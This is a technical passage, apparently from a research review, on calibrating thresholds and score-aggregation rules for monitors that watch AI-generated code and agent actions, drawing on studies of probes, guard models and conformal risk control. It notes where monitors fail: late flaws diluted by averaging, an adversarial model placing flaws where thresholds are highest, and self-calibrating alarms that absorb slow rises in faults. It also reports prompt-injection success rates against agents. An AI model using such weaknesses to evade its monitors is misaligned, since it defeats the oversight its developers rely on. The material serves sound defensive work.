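The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of test. On FineHarm, with a scorer trained to judge unfinished text, the monitors caught nearly all the unsafe outputs. On the Red Teaming data, with a general guard model as scorer, they caught less than 80%. On Mistral's solutions, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, scoring with the process reward model caught over 90% of the wrong answers, while scoring with Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. None of these experiments involved code, but they suggest that a team should work on the scorer before trying a more elaborate test.

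Schirmer and colleagues also used the procedure to limit misses. To do this, a team runs the monitor on flawed outputs and chooses the highest threshold that still catches enough of them. The sample sizes in the table still apply, but they now count flawed outputs. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, a team needs 59 flawed outputs, and if 1% of outputs are flawed, it must label about 5,900 outputs to find them. One threshold cannot always meet limits on both misses and false alarms. On MATH, a strict limit on misses led to many false alarms.

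Cheung and colleagues' guarantee would be too weak for rare flaws because it limits the share of all cases in which the accepted part contains an error. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets a 5% limit.

### Good rankings that make poor alarms

Developers often report a monitor's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to how a monitor performs under a strict false-alarm limit. Gao studied monitors that combined a probe with features of the visible text, and set their thresholds on the peak scores of good cases, with 95% confidence.

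| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| A model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | Not applicable |

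In the third test, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A secondary monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but under a strict limit a bad case is caught only if it scores higher than nearly all the good cases. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share it caught at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%.

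Chance alone does not explain the 20.0% in the third row. For the probe alone, 100 good cases had given 95% confidence that the rate was below 8.9%, but the rate on new cases was 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result at least this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution. The new cases must have differed from the old ones, and a larger sample of old cases would not correct for that difference.

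In the last test, only 23 independent good cases were available, and even a 10% limit requires 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never fired. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A monitor can also stay within an overall limit on false alarms while having a much higher false alarm rate for one group. One text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all good cases in the third test, but on 14.3% of those that involved the messaging program Slack. A code monitor could have the same problem with a rarely used programming language. To guarantee a limit for each language, a team needs a separate sample for each.

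### Thresholds that change as the file grows

A fixed threshold works poorly for the mean, because the mean varies much more in the first few steps than it does later. Suppose the step scores of flawless code are independent, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The running mean then has a standard deviation of 0.05 at step 1 and 0.005 at step 100, so a threshold set four standard deviations above the average falls from 0.25 to 0.07. At step 100, raising an alarm takes 24 steps scoring 0.90 if the threshold stays at 0.25, but only three if it changes. A single 0.90 can raise an alarm up to step 4 with the fixed threshold and up to step 18 with the changing one, so the changing threshold reduces dilution but does not remove it.

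Research on robots offers ways to build such a schedule. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) finds the average score of successful runs at each moment and the spread around it. For each run in a second group of successful runs, it then finds the furthest the score rises above that average, in units of the spread, and uses these peaks to set the threshold. The resulting limit applies to the whole run. With a separate 1% threshold at each step, false alarms would accumulate as the file grew.

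*ReAP* (2026) considers three ways to align runs of different lengths: by the fraction completed, by the time elapsed and by stage, such as moving or grasping. A file's final length isn't known while the code is being generated, so a code monitor can't use the fraction completed. It can align runs by step number or by stage, such as imports, function definitions and tests.

A threshold schedule needs enough data at every step. If only five of 300 flawless files reach step 200, the estimate of the spread there is very unreliable, and grouping the late steps together is safer. If the monitor combined scores by taking their maximum, the threshold would rise with length instead of falling. An adversarial model could exploit either kind of schedule by placing its flaw where the threshold is highest.

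### Two bounds for calibrated prefix scores

With perfectly calibrated prefix scores, a team can derive limits on alarms without collecting any peaks. Let p₀ be the score before the model has written anything, which equals the share of outputs that turn out to be flawed. Follow each output until its score first reaches the threshold λ, or until the output ends. Since the scores are a martingale, the expected score at that moment is still p₀. The score is at least λ in every output that reached the threshold and at least 0 in the others, so p₀ is at least λ times the chance of an alarm. Hence

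P(the score ever reaches λ) ≤ p₀ / λ

This is Ville's inequality, which also underlies the first version of *E-valuator*. If 1% of outputs are flawed and the threshold is 0.30, the monitor flags at most 3.3% of all outputs, whatever their length.

The second bound concerns the flagged outputs. Calibration means that a share s of the outputs with score s at the moment of the alarm are flawed. Since s is at least λ, at least 30% of the flagged outputs are flawed when the threshold is 0.30. Together, the two bounds limit the false-alarm rate per output to

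[(1 − λ) / λ] × [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

or about 2.4% in this example. They give no protection against misses. A scorer that returns 0.01 for every prefix satisfies both bounds and never raises an alarm.

Each score must be calibrated given all the scores so far, which is a stricter condition than an ordinary reliability diagram can check. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed and the scorer reads only the newest few lines. At each step, independently, it returns 0.30 for 30% of flawed outputs and 7.8% of flawless ones, and otherwise returns 0.078. These scores are calibrated at any single step. But over 20 steps, 82% of all outputs reach 0.30, although the first bound allows only 33%, and just 12% of those are flawed instead of at least 30%. This happens because the scorer ignores earlier evidence, so a flawless output has another chance of reaching 0.30 at every step.

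The bounds also fail if the code-writing model or the mix of tasks changes. They do not apply to local scores, "already unsafe" scores or an average of prefix scores. If an alarm makes the model repair its code, "flawed" must refer to what the model would have written without the alarm. A team with good prefix scores can use the bounds to choose a first threshold, but should check it against the peak scores of flawless outputs.

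### Limiting the worst losses across outputs

The guarantees so far apply to the number of errors, but some misses do far more damage than others. A team can limit this damage by applying CVaR across outputs, even if the monitor uses the mean or the maximum to combine step scores.

The method needs the damage that each past output would have caused at each possible threshold. *G-CARB* (2026) obtains similar figures for AI agents from runs recorded without a monitor. It replays each run to the point where the monitor would have stepped in and measures the harm done by then. A higher threshold lets more of the run through, so the harm never decreases as the threshold rises. *G-CARB* then uses conformal risk control to limit the average harm.

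Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended conformal risk control from averages to CVaR. They used Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula, whose value at any fixed z is at least as high as CVaR. For each output with damage L, compute

L′ = z + max(0, L − z) / q

An upper limit on the average of L′ is therefore also a limit on the CVaR of L, and ordinary conformal risk control can provide it. Let B′ be the value of L′ for the largest possible damage. The team picks the highest threshold at which

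(B′ + L′₁ + … + L′ₙ) / (n + 1) ≤ the CVaR limit

Suppose damage ranges from 0 to 50 units, q is 10%, z is 0 and the CVaR limit is 5. Then B′ is 500, so the team needs at least 99 outputs, and if it has exactly 99, none may cause any damage. With 999 outputs, the total damage can be up to 450 units, for example 50 units from each of nine outputs. The same limit on average damage would require only nine outputs, so protecting against the worst tenth takes about ten times as much data.

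The guarantee holds on average over samples. It requires exchangeable outputs, a known maximum for the damage, and damage that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The team must also choose z without looking at the outputs used to set the threshold.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on the operation of a large battery, where wrong forecasts of electricity prices cause losses. CVaR stayed within every limit they tried. Including the calibration step in the forecasting model's training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibrating after training. In a second experiment, on finding growths in medical images, calibrating after training kept missed pixels to 1% but wrongly marked up to 80% of healthy pixels. Accounting for the limit during training considerably reduced these false alarms. A monitor can therefore meet a valid guarantee and still be useless in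 practice, and retraining the scorer may help more than adjusting the threshold.

Chen and colleagues' high-probability version estimates CVaR at each threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the highest threshold for which this total is within the limit at that threshold and every lower one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs each cause 50 units of damage and the rest cause none. At q = 10%, the estimated CVaR is 5, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 7.6. With 10,000 outputs and the same proportions, the bound is 5.8.

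The test of this method used Llama 2 7B's responses to 10,000 prompts. A biased classifier filtered out toxic responses, and the original classifier took the place of human judges. CVaR stayed within the limits in all the reported settings. Two more cautious methods also respected the limits but rejected more responses than necessary. The first method is exact only for very large samples and assumes that losses vary continuously. Most code outputs cause no damage and a few cause a lot, so its margin may be wrong when the sample contains only a handful of damaging outputs.

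All these methods become harder to justify if an alarm makes the model rewrite its code. A lower threshold then prevents some flaws but triggers more rewrites, some of which break working programs, so lowering it can either reduce or increase the total damage. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that for losses between 0 and 1, m candidate thresholds and n sampled outputs, the average loss can exceed its limit by an amount on the order of √(ln m / n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 outputs this is about 0.07, far too much for a 1% limit. A team in this position can reduce the excess by comparing only a few thresholds on a large sample.

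### When the outputs change over time

A fixed threshold loses its guarantee when the code-writing model, its users or their tasks change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the threshold after every output. The method computes L′ from the observed loss L and the current value of z, then lowers the threshold if L′ is above the CVaR limit and raises it if L′ is below. A second update moves z towards the value that makes the bound tightest.

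The guarantee requires only that losses stay within a known range, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the outputs. After T outputs, the CVaR of all the losses so far exceeds its limit by at most a constant divided by √T. The constant is large enough that, with q = 10% and losses between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.3 after 10,000 outputs and about 0.1 after 100,000.

In practice the method did much better. In a test on toxic responses with q = 15% and a limit of 0.1, CVaR stayed close to the limit even as the responses grew more toxic. A threshold fixed after the first 1,000 samples was so strict that CVaR stayed far below the limit. On stock and bond returns from 1991 to 2025, CVaR over a rolling 180-day window rose modestly in crises but stayed near its target on average.

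The method needs a measurement of the actual damage from each output before it adjusts the threshold. This is a drawback for a code monitor because a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, whereas a toxicity classifier provides the measurement immediately.

Adjusting the threshold without labels, for instance to keep the share of flagged outputs at 2%, is risky. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that a threshold that adapts to harmless drift also adapts to a slow rise in real faults, so the alarm rate stays on target while the faults pass. If a coding model gradually writes more insecure code, such a monitor raises its threshold to match. Reviewing a small random sample of outputs every week, including ones that raised no alarm, would reveal the change.

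## Testing the rules against each other

At a fixed false-alarm rate, the best aggregation rule is the one that catches the most flaws. Identifying it requires an experiment, and none of the experiments below compares CVaR with the mean on security scores for steps of AI-written code. The closest ones score code steps without isolating the effect of the aggregation rule, compare rules on prompts instead of code, or apply a tail measure to something other than steps.

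### What a fair test needs

Every rule has to receive the same scores. If one monitor uses a new scorer with CVaR and another uses an old scorer with the mean, nobody can tell whether the scorer or the rule made the difference. The team should store the step scores once and replay them through each rule.

Each rule also needs its own threshold. CVaR is never lower than the mean of the same scores, so at a shared threshold it flags every output that the mean flags, and perhaps others. Whatever the data, it therefore cannot miss more flaws than the mean or raise fewer false alarms. Choosing each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate per output removes this bias from the comparison.

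Resetting the thresholds can make the rules equivalent. Suppose every finished file has 20 steps, harmless steps always score 0.05 and a flawed step scores 0.90. The mean is then 0.05 for a flawless file and 0.0925 for a file with one flaw. With a threshold of 0.09, the mean catches every flaw without a false alarm, and CVaR and the maximum would do the same with suitable thresholds. The mean becomes less reliable when harmless steps score higher in some files than in others, as in file B.

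The next table adds this variation to finished files of 200 steps. All harmless steps in a file have the same score, which varies between files around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Flawed steps and scoring errors both score 0.90. Each rule's threshold allows false alarms on at most 1% of flawless files. The last three columns give the share of flawed files each rule catches.

| Scoring errors | High scores from the flaw | Mean | CVaR, q = 10% | Maximum |
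|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 0.1% of harmless steps | 1 | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1% of harmless steps | 16 | 88% | 100% | 0% |

The maximum goes from best to useless because 18% of flawless files now contain a wrong score of 0.90, which forces its threshold above 0.90. It would do better if real flaws tended to score higher than errors. CVaR is best in the other two rows, but in the middle row it still misses nine in ten flaws. The ranking of the rules depends on how the scorer behaves, so a result from one scorer may not hold for another.

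A monitor can also rank outputs well and still catch no flaws under a limit on false alarms. Suppose 80% of failed runs and 15% of successful ones receive the highest possible score, and the rest all receive the same lower score. The AUROC is 0.825, but a 10% limit on false alarms requires a threshold above the highest score, so the monitor never fires. Ties like this kept about half of the coarse-scored PrefixGuard monitors from firing. A test should therefore report the share of flaws caught at the chosen limit alongside any AUROC.

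An overall catch rate can hide large differences by file length and flaw position. The running mean dilutes a late flaw more than an early one, so a test set with mostly early flaws overstates its performance. In Yu and colleagues' data, the vulnerable code and the functions that call it typically don't appear in full until about 60% of the way through a file's tokens, so late evidence is common.

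Three length bands and three positions make nine groups. With 100 flawed outputs in each, a catch rate near 50% is accurate to about ten percentage points. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, finding 900 natural ones means labelling about 90,000 outputs. Planting the same flaw early, midway and late in files that reviewers have found flawless needs less labelling. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the team should check the result on a smaller natural sample.

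An alarm should count as a catch only if it arrives in time. If an agent executes code as it writes it, the alarm must come before the flawed step runs. If nothing runs until the file is finished, the alarm can come any time up to the end of the file. When the monitor uses local scores, alarms that come before the flaw need separate treatment, because a rule that fires at random on 5% of all outputs also flags 5% of the flawed ones without detecting anything.

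Finally, the team should compare the rules output by output. Suppose both rules score the same 400 flawed outputs, and CVaR catches 60 that the mean misses, while the mean catches 40 that CVaR misses. CVaR leads by five percentage points, but if the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The outputs that both rules catch or both miss provide no evidence about which is better. If the team has tried several values of q, it must choose one before looking at these outputs, because the value that scores best will look better than it is.

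### SecCodePRM on finished and unfinished code

SecCodePRM is the published system closest to the monitor described here. Yu and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model. SecCodePRM uses an exponentially weighted average that gives a step with safety margin r a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ), where τ is the temperature, so the riskiest steps count most.

At τ = 1 on the margin scale, file A has a weighted margin of 0.52, equivalent to a risk score of 0.24. Yu and colleagues use a detection threshold of 0.5. File A would pass whether the threshold applies to the margin or to the risk. If four of the 20 steps scored 0.90, which is close to the average for vulnerable PrimeVul functions, the weighted risk would be 0.54 and the plain mean 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, only the weighted risk would detect the flaw.

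The table shows the results on finished code. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of flaws caught). The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the SVEN test contains equal numbers of vulnerable and secure samples.

| Test set | F1, SecCodePRM | F1, best competitor | Flawed samples missed | Flawless samples flagged |
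|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, four types of flaw | 72% | 70% | About 28% | About 28% |
| PrimeVul pairs | 96.7% | 63.2% | 6.3% | 0% |
| PreciseBugs | 59% | 48% | 33% | About 15% |

The PrimeVul result is striking because the detector has to tell each vulnerable function from its repaired version. SecCodePRM judged both functions correctly in 93.7% of pairs, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4 when asked to reason step by step and 22.7% for random guessing. On SVEN, its lead over the best competitor is only two points of F1, but its accuracy is clearly better, at 72% against 60%.

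These results support the system as a whole. Every competitor is a different detector with its own model and training, and none is SecCodePRM with a plain mean. The weighting could account for much of the lead, or SecCodePRM's scores could be good enough that a plain mean with its own threshold would do equally well.

Yu and colleagues also tested unfinished code, but there they judged each step separately, so they used no aggregation rule. The last column of the next table shows the accuracy of a scorer that calls every step safe, based on the average share of vulnerable steps in each test set.

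| Test set | F1, SecCodePRM | F1, best competitor | Accuracy, SecCodePRM | Accuracy of "always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 50.2% | 25.5% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| PrimeVul | 55.7% | 21.4% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| ReposVul | 23.8% | 0.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| PreciseBugs | 90.0% | 16.9% | 93.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy is useless here because a scorer that never flags anything gets higher accuracy on all four sets. F1 is more informative, and SecCodePRM has a much higher F1 than the general models.

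The PreciseBugs figure is doubtful, however. The paper reports an F1 of 100% in the text but 90% in the table. Even 90% is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 93.9%, because both can be true only if at least 27% of the steps are vulnerable, and the share is about 2% in the dataset statistics. The other three rows are consistent with their datasets.

A monitor can also perform worse than its step-level results suggest. On SVEN, SecCodePRM had a precision of 45% and a recall of 56%, which means that it flagged about 4% of the harmless steps. If these errors were independent, a monitor that raised an alarm at any flagged step could stop about 45% of flawless files with 14 steps. It would stop fewer if the errors cluster.

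### Choosing the best of ten programs

In an appendix, the paper compares several aggregation rules on a different task, ranking candidate programs. A code-writing model produced ten candidates for each SVEN prompt. SecCodePRM gave each candidate one score, and the researchers measured how often the highest-ranked candidates were secure. No rule had a threshold, so the test did not measure false alarms or how early a monitor would fire.

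| How the step scores become one score | Top choice secure | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| Last step, lowest step, plain mean or yes/no | 85% | 79% | 80% |
| Lowest weighted step | 85% | 74% | 77% |
| Weighted average | 62% | 74% | 72% |
| Weighted average reduced to yes/no | 85% | 79% | 80% |

The scores measure safety, so the lowest step score corresponds to the maximum risk. The lowest score and the plain mean share a row, so the results show no difference between them, although this is the most relevant comparison. Yu and colleagues write that all the alternatives improved substantially on the baseline, but the weighted average did worse than the baseline on the top choice.

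A likely reason is that the appendix defines the weights with the opposite sign. They are proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the safety score, so the safest steps count most. At τ = 1, these weights give file A a risk of 0.058, compared with 0.24 under the main formula and 0.0925 under the plain mean. File B gets 0.10 under all three. The appendix version therefore ranks B as riskier than A and gives a dangerous step even less weight than the mean does. If the experiment used the weights as written, its 62% result doesn't count against the main formula.

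The last row suggests that chance also played a part. Reducing the weighted average to a yes or no discards information and leaves many candidates tied, yet the share of secure top choices rose from 62% to 85%. These figures match 8 and 11 out of 13, and the 92% that a perfect choice would have achieved matches 12 out of 13, so the whole increase may come from three prompts.

Choosing among candidates is also easier in one respect than raising alarms. If the scorer rates every database program 0.20 too high, the order of the ten candidates for a database task does not change, but a monitor with one threshold for all tasks would raise more false alarms on database programs. SecCodePRM does help with selection. On CWEval, with the larger of two code-writing models, its top choice was both secure and working in 54.6% of cases, compared with 41.6% when selection used the model's own probabilities.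 But this result is only weak evidence about which rule would make the better alarm.

### Probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini contains the clearest evidence against the plain mean, although the probes monitored prompts rather than generated code. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 short texts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The hardest test used prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. In some of these prompts, the researchers inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

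The table groups the probes by how the team trained them. "Overall error" is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Training | Rule at test time | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the mean | Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear, with the mean | Peak of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
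| Attention | Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention | Maximum | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Sliding windows | Highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Sliding windows | Maximum | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention, including long prompts | Learned weighted average | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks and 812 harmless long prompts. If so, the mean missed 229 attacks, the highest window missed seven, and the probe both trained and tested with the maximum missed one. The mean's failure is expected because even a 10,000-token attack makes up only about 1% of such a prompt, so averaging keeps only about 1% of the difference the attack makes to the scores.

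The two linear rows come closest to testing the rules on the same scores, because both probes had the same training and differed only in the final rule. The moving average found nearly all the long attacks, but its false-alarm rate on long prompts was 13.6%, compared with 0.5% for the mean. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean, and its overall error was higher. Because each threshold was set on short validation texts, the two rules had very different false-alarm rates on long prompts, and the table doesn't show how many attacks the mean would have caught at 13.6%. The scores may also have differed, because Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which could differ between rows.

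The window probe's advantage over the mean is much harder to attribute to a difference in false alarms. Its false-alarm rate on long prompts was only 0.7 percentage points higher, yet it missed 3.0% of the attacks, compared with 99.1% for the mean. Some of the advantage may come from the probe itself, because the window probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and the linear probe does not. The linear probes may also be weaker than necessary. On a separate group of public datasets, they did much worse than a simple logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers attribute this to training settings meant for larger probes.

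Averaging worked well in some of the study's tests. When the training data included long prompts, a learned weighted average missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but training then cost 22 times as much. On the public datasets, where the training and test texts were similar, the learned average had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for a version trained and tested with the maximum. Peak-based rules seem to matter most when the monitor scores outputs much longer than those it was trained on.

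Kramár and colleagues did not test CVaR. With q = 10%, its tail in a 900,000-token prompt would contain 90,000 tokens, and an attack of 10,000 tokens would fill only a ninth of it. The study therefore supports windows and maximums more than CVaR with a fixed fraction. The probes read complete prompts, and the study did not examine whether they could stop an answer partway through. The long-attack figures combine all three positions of the harmful request.

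### Tails over continuations and outcomes

Kavumba and colleagues compared the mean with the maximum when they built StreamGuard, their forecasting guard for chat. They used each method to combine the danger scores of a prefix's 16 sampled continuations into one training target, and trained a separate guard for each method. They did not combine the scores of successive steps.

| Target computed from 16 continuations | Alarm in time | Late | Missed | Hard harmless responses flagged |
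|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The first three result columns come from 813 unsafe responses. The last comes from a different benchmark, whose harmless responses use words typical of dangerous ones. This benchmark is essential because a guard that flagged every response would score perfectly on the 813 unsafe ones.

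The maximum produced earlier alarms but also more false ones, as expected from a rule that exaggerates small risks. If 5% of a prefix's continuations are dangerous, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is dangerous is 56%. Kavumba and colleagues kept the mean because it gave the best overall balance, with an F1 averaging 81.9% across six sets of responses, compared with 79.0% for the maximum. They did not reset the thresholds to equalise false alarms, so part of the difference may only reflect a more sensitive setting. They also did not test CVaR, which at q = 10% would probably behave much like the maximum on so few continuations.

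In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, the tail consists of possible outcomes of one action. Before an AI agent acts, the method of Pan and colleagues samples 200 outcomes, gives each a cost, and takes a weighted average of the worst 11. The weights increase with cost, but the largest is only 5% above the smallest, so the result is practically CVaR with q of about 5%. If this average exceeds what remains of a safety budget for the whole task, the agent must choose another action.

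Pan and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the tail with the average over all outcomes. The table shows the success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions directly in the agent's prompt, and how often the agent completed its task when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, tail | Attacks that succeed, average | Tasks completed, tail | Tasks completed, average |
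|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43.5% | 69.8% | 58.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.4% | 96.5% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.4% | 77.8% | 94.8% | 91.8% |

The average of all outcomes is never higher than the average of the worst, so with the budget unchanged at 20, the version using the average would reject fewer actions and let more attacks through for that reason alone. A fair test would lower that version's budget until both versions rejected the same share of harmless actions. Pan and colleagues do not report doing this, so the result is weaker support for the tail than it appears.

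Three of the four models completed fewer harmless tasks with the average, although a looser check should interfere less with such tasks. This may be a real advantage of the tail, but it may also be noise or an unreported difference between the versions, because another result in the same experiment is just as hard to explain. When the researchers removed the weights within the tail, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 48.4% to 63.0%. The weights differ by no more than 5%, so they can change the tail average by less than 1% of the spread between the 11 costs, which is too little to explain the increase.

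The paper's false-positive rates don't show which rule works better. The paper reports 36.7% for the full method and 43.3% for GPT-4o with no defence, though without a defence there can be no false alarms. Both figures are exactly 100% minus the share of tasks completed on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, so they count every failed task, whether or not the method blocked anything.

### Worst steps and surprising tokens

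He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, question whether any rule for combining step scores can be enough. They studied agents that use only legitimate tools but drift from the task their user authorised. Their first experiment paired each of 108 harmless runs with a drifting run that was identical up to some step. The runs averaged about five steps. Nine measures of how suspicious a single step looks, each computed by three language models, reached an AUROC of at most 0.735.

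The researchers instead had a language model rate each run for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence, and took the step with the largest departure. The AUROC was then between 0.975 and 0.989. This improvement is not evidence for taking the maximum over steps, because the scores changed too. The two AUROCs are also not directly comparable, since the first is for ranking steps and the second is for ranking whole runs.

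The labels also lowered the first figure. He and colleagues counted every step of a drifting run as positive, including the early steps it shared with its harmless partner. If drift starts halfway through, half of the positive steps look exactly like harmless ones, and even a perfect step scorer could not exceed an AUROC of 0.75. A test of code monitors would have the same problem if it labelled every step of a flawed file as flawed, so a fair test of local scores needs labels that show where the flaw is.

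They do count false alarms correctly for their finished monitor, by whether it ever fires during a harmless run. With the two larger models as scorers, it fired on at most 4.2% of harmless runs in each of three sets of tasks, and its F1 score for drift exceeded 93%. The three sets contain only 80 harmless runs in total, so a single false alarm can account for 4.2% in one of them. The monitor evaluates each step given the task and all earlier steps, then tracks both the latest deviation and a decaying total.

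Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, apply CVaR to tokens to decide whether a language model should submit an answer or withhold it. Each token has a surprise value, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The system averages the highest 10% of these values in the answer and withholds the answer if the average is too high.

One of their tests used programming problems from LiveCodeBench. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per problem, a threshold on this tail score cut wrong submissions from 11.8% to 4.8% of all problems, and 91.9% of the programs submitted under the threshold were correct. This test applies CVaR to generated code, but it scores the tokens of a finished answer and targets wrong programs instead of insecure ones. The two error rates compare using a threshold with using none, so they do not show whether the tail is better than the mean.

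Chen and Li's theory does address that choice. Suppose an answer has a fixed length and only certain critical tokens carry information about whether it is right. The other tokens add random noise. Let V_C be the variance of the noise in the sum over the critical tokens and V_B the variance in the sum over the rest. Adding up all the tokens preserves the difference between right and wrong answers but includes both kinds of noise, with a standard deviation of √(V_C + V_B). If the tail contains exactly the critical tokens, the difference is the same and the standard deviation is only √V_C. The tail therefore separates right from wrong answers better than the mean by a factor of

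√(1 + V_B / V_C)

The separation improves by about 5% when V_B is a tenth of V_C and doubles when V_B is three times V_C. If the other tokens add no noise, the tail and the mean rank the answers in the same order, as they did in the example where every harmless step scored 0.05.

The formula also suggests when CVaR could help with code steps. Suppose a flawed step's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 and each harmless step's score has an independent standard deviation of 0.02. In a 20-step file with one flaw, V_C is 0.01 and V_B is 19 × 0.0004 = 0.0076, so a tail that held only the flawed step would separate files 1.3 times as well as the mean. In a 200-step file, the factor would be 3.0. But CVaR with q = 10% would average the flawed step with one harmless step in the short file and 19 in the long one, so it would achieve only part of this gain. A team can measure both variances on its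 own labelled files before it builds anything. If V_B / V_C is close to zero, replacing the mean is unlikely to be worth the effort for files of that length.
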